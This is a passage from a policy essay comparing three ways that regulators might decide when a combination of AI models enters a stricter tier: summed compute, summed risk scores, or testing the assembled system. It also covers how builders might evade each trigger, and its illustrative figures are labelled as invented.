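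None of these proposals gives a formula for when a combination enters a stricter tier. A regulator could add fractions of training compute, add fractions of a risk score, or test the assembled system. The following comparison is a thought experiment, since no published source appears to make it. It uses the vulnerable-code test, with an invented limit of 20% and invented compute fractions.

| Pair | Sum of compute fractions | Sum of score fractions | Score together |
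|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0/20 + 2/20 = 0.1 | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0/20 + 0/20 = 0 | 0% |
| Two similar models (invented) | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 15/20 + 15/20 = 1.5 | 15% if neither helps the other |

Only the first pair exceeds 20% and belongs in the stricter tier. The compute sum flags only the second pair, and the score sum flags only the third. Other compute figures could have put the first pair above 1, but only by chance, because training compute does not show which models will comply with a harmful request.

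### Adding training compute

Like the existing compute thresholds, a compute sum does not count tools, scaffolds or extra copies of a model. It also catches many harmless systems. If a company used one large model to translate documents and another to check the translations, the sum could easily exceed 1.

Adding up compute has a practical advantage. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that compute is relatively simple to define and measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less optimistic, because a law has to settle questions such as whether to count failed training runs. The company that combines two models also usually doesn't know how much compute their developers used. Regulators could solve this by publishing each model's compute as a fraction of the threshold.

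A builder could evade the summation rule by replacing a large model with a smaller one trained on the large model's outputs, since the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Two companies could also run one model each and exchange the results, so that neither had a total above 1.

### Adding risk scores

The sum of the parts' test scores is more closely related to the harm, but it fails as a measure when the parts have complementary skills. For example, if the test is to produce a complete financial report, an agent that can only search scores 0, and so does one that can only extract figures. The scores of any number of such specialists would add up to 0, however well they worked together.

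The sum overstates the hazard of models that duplicate each other. Two models that succeed on the same 15% of tasks still succeed on only 15% together, but their fractions add up to 1.5. A company that kept a second model as a backup could therefore enter the stricter tier without becoming any more dangerous.

Developers or independent testers could apply this trigger if everyone used the same test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. A developer could also evade the trigger by dividing a dangerous system into specialists that each score 0.

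Regulators might improve the score by testing each model with a standard set of partners, as package designers do when they calculate a criticality safety index from a whole stack. Even a model that always refuses could then receive a high score. But the score would depend heavily on the partners, as it did in the vulnerable-code test, and a future partner might produce a much higher one.

### Testing the assembled system

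The third trigger would put a system in the stricter tier if it scored above 20% when tested as a whole. The builder would have to repeat the test after certain changes, such as a new model, a tool that can act outside the system, a removed safeguard or a large increase in the number of agents. Of the three pairs in the table, this trigger covers only the first, and only if someone submits that pair for testing.

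The test would still miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out. It could also flag useful systems such as Big Sleep, which might score highly because finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix them. A long list of changes that trigger testing would lead to many unnecessary tests, for instance when a builder added a calendar.

The builder is the obvious choice to test the combined system because it knows what it has connected. Goemans and colleagues also think the builder is best placed to take some responsibility when its system greatly increases a model's capabilities. A regulator could exempt small builders or ordinary products to save money, but a small builder can still make a dangerous scaffold.

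A builder could avoid a new test by splitting a large change into many small ones. Suppose a system scores 12% in its full test, and the builder must repeat that test after any change that raises a quick check by at least 3 points. Five changes of 2 points each would bring the system to 22% without a new test. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a similar risk from long-running agents, whose minor changes can add up to something outside the original assessment. The regulator could prevent splitting by measuring the rise since the last full test, so that the second change would bring the total to 4 points and require a new test.

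A builder could also submit two halves of a system separately and connect them later. The rule would therefore have to treat a new connection as a change, and count components that work together even if different companies own them.

These controls would not reach a person who privately copies text between two models. Cloud companies might notice some cases. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining warnings about suspicious content with signs of unusually heavy computing, but they are unsure whether this would be legally or commercially feasible. Even then, a few short exchanges would not stand out. The best opportunity to find the danger in private combinations is before release, when a developer can test its new model with those that people already have.
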